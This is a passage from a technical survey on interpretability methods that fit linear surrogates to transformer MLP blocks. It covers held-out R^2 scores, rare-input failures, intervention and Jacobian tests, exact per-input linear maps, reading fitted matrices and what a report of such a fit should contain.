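Bahri and colleagues keep the existing residual stream and use ridge regression to predict what the deleted layer would have added to it. They then reduce the fitted matrix to rank 64. The maps help in most of their tests. In Qwen2.5-14B with a quarter of the layers removed, they raise accuracy from 53.3 to 56.3. In Vicuna-7B they sometimes lower accuracy, and under one rule for choosing layers it fell from 55.3 to 50.9.

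They also tested an affine map that predicts the whole outgoing stream, and it did much worse than this method. In Qwen2-1.5B it scored between 35.7 and 38.0, while guessing would give about 36. By the earlier algebra for stream-to-stream maps, the two fits are identical without a penalty or a rank limit, so the ridge penalty or the rank limit must cause the difference. If they also cut the second map to rank 64, it would discard most of the stream, which would explain scores near guessing.

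#### MLP blocks on their own

Cunegatti and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, because they fit separate maps for attention and MLP blocks in ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each replacement has the form

$$\hat y = g \odot x + b + U(x - \mu)$$

where $g$ scales each input coordinate, $\mu$ is the average input, and $U$ is a matrix of limited rank. For attention blocks the limit is 256. For MLP blocks it is 4,096, which is no limit at all in their two main test models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, because the streams there have 3,072 and 2,560 coordinates. The MLP replacements in those models are therefore full linear surrogates. This also explains why it made no difference whether the MLP blocks shared one set of input directions or each had its own, since either set covers the whole input space.

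With a quarter of the attention blocks and a quarter of the MLP blocks replaced, the instruction-tuned models kept 84.6% of their accuracy on average. The base models' perplexity rose to 2.42 times the original, an increase of about 0.88 nats in loss. At half that compression, the figures were 93.4% and 1.40 times.

Separate tests on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, which appear to change only the MLP blocks, allow an estimate of loss recovered:

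| Model | Original perplexity on WikiText-2 | A quarter of MLP blocks deleted | A quarter replaced by linear maps | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.8 | at least 45.3 | 14.0 | at least 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7 | 23.6 | 19.1 | about 38% |

(The Llama figures are bounds because the paper gives the deletion result for a different choice of blocks, the one that did least harm.)

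The linear maps clearly reproduce part of what these blocks contribute, and more in Llama than in Qwen. But the loss still rises substantially, by 0.58 nats with seven blocks replaced in Llama and 0.34 nats with nine replaced in Qwen. The percentages are also measured against zero ablation, which tends to make a replacement look better, and the selection rule favoured blocks that a linear map could replace well.

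The same caution applies to a more dramatic result for Llama 3.2 3B. Deleting a quarter of both kinds of block raised perplexity to about 11,000, and replacing only the deleted MLP blocks with linear maps brought it back down to 17. One of those MLP blocks may write the model's massive activations. Losing these activations can be enough to ruin a model's predictions, and a linear map can easily restore them. Repeating the test with the original outputs kept at the few positions with massive activations, and mean ablation at all other positions, would show how much the linear maps contribute elsewhere.

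## What a high or low score says about the block

A high held-out $R^2$ means that one affine map predicts most of a block's output variance on one kind of text. This is direct evidence that the block is "simple" in only one of at least four senses of the word.

### Four meanings of "simple"

A function is linear, in this literature's loose sense, if one matrix and one bias give its output for every input. It is low-rank if its output varies along only a few directions. It is short to describe if a few numbers or lines of code specify it exactly. And it is understandable if a person can explain what it does and predict its output on new text. These properties come apart easily:

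| Function of a 768-number input | Linear | Low-rank | Short to describe | Understandable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the input by −0.5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Full-rank matrix fitted to a block | yes | no | no | not yet |
| Random matrix generated from a seed | yes | no | yes | no |
| Write a vector $v$ if $s \cdot x$ exceeds 2 | no | yes | yes | if $s$ and $v$ have clear meanings |
| Token table | no | no | no, it is very large | yes, row by row |

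Knowing that the block is close to the fitted matrix makes the algebra easier, but it doesn't explain what any of the matrix's 589,824 entries are for.

The threshold unit in the fourth row shows the opposite problem. If $s \cdot x$ is standard normal and the threshold is $t$, the best straight line has

$$R^2 = \frac{n(t)^2}{\Phi(t)\,(1-\Phi(t))}$$

where $n$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. This is 0.64 for a threshold of 0, 0.13 for a threshold of 2 and 0.015 for a threshold of 3. The rule is equally easy to state in all three cases. A low linear score is therefore no evidence that a block is complicated, since a block made of rarely active threshold units would also score low.

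### Reading the scores together

There is no natural cut-off for a "high" linear score, so the score is more informative alongside those of a token table and a full-size nonlinear student. A linear score of 0.70 is close to the best anyone has achieved if the student scores 0.72, but far from it if the student scores 0.99.

| Result on held-out text | Reading it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
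| Linear map and token table both high | The current token largely determines the output, and a matrix can approximate the result. The role of context is still open. | Fit the two together and see what the linear map adds within each token |
| Only the linear map high | The output follows context in a nearly linear way, or a few extreme positions dominate the variance | Refit without first positions, then intervene on the inputs |
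| Only the token table high | The block is mostly a lookup that one matrix can't reproduce | Put the table in the block's place and measure the loss |
| Both low, student high | The block uses context nonlinearly, and the text is sufficient to learn how | Compare students built from products with GELU students of growing width |
| All three low | Nothing yet about the block | Check the recorded data, then train the student on more text |
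| Linear $R^2$ high, little loss recovered | The map fits the large part of the output, while the model's predictions depend on the rest | Score coordinates separately and find the tokens with the largest rise in loss |

When all three scores are low, the first thing to check is the experiment. Running the recorded inputs through the block's own weights must reproduce the recorded outputs, up to rounding. If it doesn't, the researcher has hooked the wrong point in the layer. Otherwise, the student needs more text or better training.

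The first block of Pythia-160m fits the first row, because a token table reproduces it exactly and the linear map scores 0.92. It may also fit the last row, because the surrogate adds 52 points of perplexity, but that depends on how much ablating the block would add. No one has published token-table scores for the other 35 blocks in Whipp's survey, so a high linear score there could fit either of the first two rows.

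### Rare inputs

A surrogate can have a high average score and still fail completely on rare inputs. Suppose a block's ordinary output has variance 1 and is exactly linear, but at one token in 10,000 the block adds a vector of length 10 that the surrogate misses. These additions have a variance of about 0.01, so the surrogate still scores 0.99. A test set of 3,000 tokens, about the size in Whipp's main survey, has a 74% chance of containing no such token. The score therefore doesn't show whether the block matters to the model mainly on those tokens.

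In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found failures of this kind in small transformers trained to match brackets. They simplified the keys and queries, the vectors that determine which positions an attention head attends to, by keeping only the directions with the largest singular values. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns like those in training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect.

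A simplified model can also lead someone to overestimate the original. When Friedman and colleagues forced each position to attend to only one other position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. In a second task, predicting the next character of computer code, the gaps between simplified and original models were larger for predictions that depend on using one particular feature precisely.

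These experiments simplify attention rather than MLP blocks, so they don't show how often MLP surrogates fail this way. But a surrogate has the same weakness that caused the first failure, because it also keeps whatever explains most of the variance in one sample. The remedy is to score it on far more text than the fit needed. Scoring takes only a forward pass, so a researcher can run millions of tokens, including code and other languages, and read the passages where the unexplained part is largest.

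### Good predictions from the wrong inputs

Two functions can agree on all the sampled text and still work differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example. The original network computes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately, and a transcoder trained on it learns the same solution by default. Olah then made 5% of the data a single repeated input, with ones in the first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed a unit, absent from the original network, that detected this input as a whole and output the whole answer.

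Olah presents the note as preliminary. In his example, memorisation requires both the repeated input and the pressure to keep few units active. A linear surrogate has no such pressure and no spare units, so it can't memorise in this way. It can still rely on inputs that the block doesn't use.

Suppose that a block computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ from a standard normal coordinate $a$. An earlier layer happens to have written a slightly noisy copy of $|a|$ into another coordinate, $b$, which the block doesn't use. Since

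$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}|a|$$

least squares gives both coordinates a weight of about 0.5. If the noise has variance 0.01, the score rises from 0.73 with $a$ alone to 0.99. The surrogate is now an excellent predictor and a wrong account of the block, because half of its prediction comes from a coordinate with no effect on the output. More text from the same source would not expose this. (With Gaussian inputs it couldn't happen, because the fitted matrix would equal the average Jacobian, which is zero for an unused coordinate.)

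The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this general difficulty the "proxy fidelity problem". In its example, finding no deception circuit in a replacement model doesn't show that the original has none. This applies even more strongly to a linear surrogate, because a matrix can't contain a threshold or a logical AND. The surrogate will lack both whatever the block does.

#### Intervening on the inputs

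Changing the inputs exposes the error in the ReLU example. If a researcher changes $b$ and leaves $a$ alone, the block's output stays the same, while the surrogate predicts a change about half as large as the change in $b$. For a real block, the test has four steps:

1. Pick a direction in the residual stream and two token positions.
2. Give the first position the second one's value along that direction, and recompute the normalised input.
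3. Record the change $\Delta x$ in the block's input and the change $\Delta y$ in its output.
4. Repeat for many pairs and compute

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert \Delta y - W\Delta x \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \Delta y \rVert^2}$$

Changing the residual stream instead of the normalised input avoids moving the input along the one direction that LayerNorm removes, where the surrogate's weights are arbitrary. Taking the new value from a real token keeps the change to a plausible size, but the combination of old and new values may never occur in text.

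A related test looks for interactions. Split the input into two parts, $p$ and $q$, and replace each with its value from another token, $p'$ and $q'$. For any affine function,

$$f(p,q) - f(p',q) - f(p,q') + f(p',q') = 0$$

A large result means that the effect of one part depends on the other, and a matrix cannot reproduce that dependence however it is refitted. Whipp's "conjunction index" is similar. It measures how the response collapses when he blanks out two halves of the input, and it is 0 for the linear map, about 0.31 for the map with added products and about 0.90 for the small GELU network. These values describe the replacements, so the original blocks would have to be measured in the same way to show whether they combine their inputs as the GELU network does.

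#### Comparing Jacobians

The Jacobian covers all small interventions at one input. A surrogate's Jacobian is $W$ everywhere, and its average squared difference from the block's splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert J(x) - W \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}[J(x)] - W \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert J(x) - \mathbb{E}[J(x)] \rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The last term measures how much the block's response varies between inputs, which no fixed matrix can follow. The term before it measures how far the surrogate is from even the average response. In the ReLU example these are 0.25 and 0.24, despite an $R^2$ of 0.99.

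Computing full Jacobians at thousands of tokens takes a lot of compute. Olah avoids this by multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector and comparing the results. If the vector's entries are independent standard normals, the expected squared difference equals the sum of squared entries of $J - W$. Adding this comparison to the transcoder's training objective removed the memorising unit from his toy model, although some other units stayed slightly distorted. For a surrogate, drawing the random vectors with the covariance of the real inputs is better, because the test then gives little weight to changes that rarely occur.

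Cosine similarity, which Shabalin and Piotrowski used for transcoders, can be high even when two Jacobians differ in most directions, because one direction can dominate it. If $J$ and $W$ share one component of size 100 and are otherwise unrelated, with 768 further components of size 1 each, their cosine is 0.93. A replacement can also be useful without matching the Jacobian exactly. Olah expects real Jacobians to contain many small components that arise only because several features share the same neurons, and he sees no reason to reproduce them.

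Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders twice from different random starts. In their smallest dictionary, of about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and most of these were copies of single neurons. They treat a match as a sign that the feature corresponds to something in the block. A closed-form surrogate comes out the same every time it is fitted on the same data, so its stability is not evidence of this kind. The nearest equivalent is to refit on different documents, but that would still reproduce the false weight on $b$ as long as $b$ keeps tracking $|a|$.

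#### Replacing several blocks

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a check that uses the whole model and replaces its MLP blocks in three ways. The first replaces all the blocks and gives each replacement the inputs from the original model. The second also replaces all the blocks but lets errors from earlier replacements reach later ones. The third replaces one block at a time. If the replacements reproduced each block's computation exactly, all three results would be similar.

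Giving every surrogate the original inputs would help explain why Balogh's twelve surrogates do so much more damage together than their individual effects suggest. If the damage remained, it would come mainly from errors that reinforce each other. If it mostly disappeared, the surrogates would be failing on inputs unlike those used to fit them.

Replacing one MLP block preserves the order of the model's steps, but a map across several layers may not. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a Boolean model with a known mechanism to test transcoders whose features write to several later layers. These transcoders can reproduce the model's behaviour while replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step effects. A single matrix fitted across several layers could misrepresent the mechanism in a similar way.

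### Exact linear maps for a single input

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, James Golden writes a whole model's output for a given text as a sum with one term per token, where each term is a matrix multiplied by that token's input embedding. The relative error is below $10^{-13}$ in models as large as Qwen 3 14B, which is far more accurate than any surrogate in the studies above. But the matrices are computed for that particular text, so the error doesn't measure how well a single linear map would fit across many inputs.

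The method relies on many operations in these models having the form $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$. Golden runs the model once and freezes the parts that make $A$ vary, namely the divisors in the normalisation steps, the attention weights and the nonlinear factors in the activations. The remaining computation is linear, and its Jacobian is the desired matrix.

For the activation function $z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$, the sigmoid is 0.881 at $z = 2$. Freezing it there gives the linear function $0.881z$, which returns the correct output of 1.76. The ordinary derivative at that point is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead. At $z = -2$, the frozen factor is 0.119. Each linear function therefore matches the activation exactly at its own point, but their slopes differ by a factor of about seven.

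Exactness at one input is no evidence of linearity, because every function has it. For any $f$ and any non-zero $x$, the matrix

$$A = \frac{f(x)\,x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

satisfies $Ax = f(x)$. This works even if $f$ returns random numbers. A fixed linear function requires the same matrix to work for other inputs, and Golden reports that his matrices don't. He has to recompute them for every text, and a short distance away in embedding space they become extremely different. He calls the models globally nonlinear himself.

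The matrices can still be useful for studying one prediction. Golden finds that they are close to low-rank, and he uses a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" to steer other texts. In one of three pilot examples, Qwen 3 8B continues "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. He takes this as validation that the matrix captures the concept, but the result doesn't show that the matrix describes the model's computation on the new text. A matrix close to rank 1 sends almost every input to the same output direction, so steering with it may work much like adding a fixed vector, a well-known steering method.

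### Reading the fitted matrix

Once a surrogate has passed the intervention tests, its matrix is worth interpreting. Decomposing $W$ into singular vectors pairs input directions with output directions, but a large singular value may belong to an input direction that hardly varies in real text.

It is safer to start from the surrogate's predictions. Let $u_1, u_2, \dots$ be their principal components on held-out text, and let $r_i = W^\top u_i$. Then

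$$u_i \cdot (\hat y - \bar y) = r_i \cdot (x - \bar x)$$

Each output direction $u_i$ now has a matching input direction $r_i$, and the pairs are ordered by how much predicted variance they account for. A researcher can list the passages where $r_i \cdot (x - \bar x)$ is highest and lowest to see what triggers the write along $u_i$. Whipp suggests that his low-rank blocks act like one or a few stored memories. For GPT-2's block 2, this list would test the idea directly. If only first positions appear at the top, the main direction handles a massive activation rather than a memory of any content.

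The entries of $r_i$ are the weights the surrogate applies to the input coordinates, but they can be misleading when those coordinates are correlated, as with $a$ and $b$ above. It is therefore useful to compute $\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,r_i$ as well, which gives the covariance of each input coordinate with $r_i \cdot x$ and so shows what the inputs look like when the direction is active.

#### Projection to the vocabulary

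To see how a direction $u_i$ affects the next-token prediction, one can multiply it by the final normalisation's learned scale and then by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final stream into a score for each token, and list the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Belrose and Rigg note that singular vectors of MLP weight matrices are often interpretable in this way, and suggest trying the same with quadratic approximations.

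The projection ignores everything that later layers do to the direction, so it suits late blocks best. Golden used a similar method on his input-specific matrices and found the lists for early layers unintelligible. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", clear concepts appeared by layer 25 of Qwen 3 14B. An unreadable list from an early block therefore doesn't mean the direction is meaningless.

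People can also over-interpret a readable list. For the same text, the lists at layer 28 include "bridge" and "exit", but also "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Kuwait". The final layer's place names include Kuwait, Edmonton and Tulsa, and Golden describes them as locations with notable bridges. That may be right, but most lists of cities could be explained the same way. To check whether the interpretation has any support, one could give a second person the lists from real and random directions without saying which is which.

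#### Checks against the original block

Balogh dropped the explanation that function words such as "the" needed the nonlinearity, because whether a token was a function word had a correlation of only 0.002 at layer 1 and 0.05 at layer 23 with the actual rise in loss. The explanation had seemed convincing because the direction his gate used to choose between surrogate and block correlated with whether a token was a function word, at 0.18 to 0.62 across the layers of GPT-2 Medium.

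Belrose and Rigg's test on digits shows a good way to check a direction. As they removed the main input directions of the linear approximation, the original network's accuracy fell at almost exactly the same rate as the approximation's. For an MLP block, a researcher would replace the input's value along one direction with its value from another token, then compare the change in the original block's output along $u_i$ with the surrogate's prediction. The researcher would repeat this with random directions of the same variance as a control, because removing enough variance along any direction can change the output.

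If the change is as predicted, the pair $r_i$, $u_i$ describes something the block does on such inputs. Testing whether the model uses it requires removing the component of the block's output along $u_i$ and measuring the loss.

### What to report

A report of a linear fit should contain:

- the model, the block number and whether counting starts at 0, and the exact points where the input and output were recorded;
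- the text, the number of tokens and distinct tokens, the split by document and the ridge penalty;
- the total held-out $R^2$ and the median per-coordinate $R^2$, with and without first positions;
- the scores of a token table, the joint fit and a full-size student on the same test text;
- the swap cost in nats, with the cost of mean ablation beside it;
- the score on at least one kind of text that played no part in the fit, and examples of the largest errors;
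- the agreement between surrogate and block when the inputs change, if the report makes any claim about how the block works.
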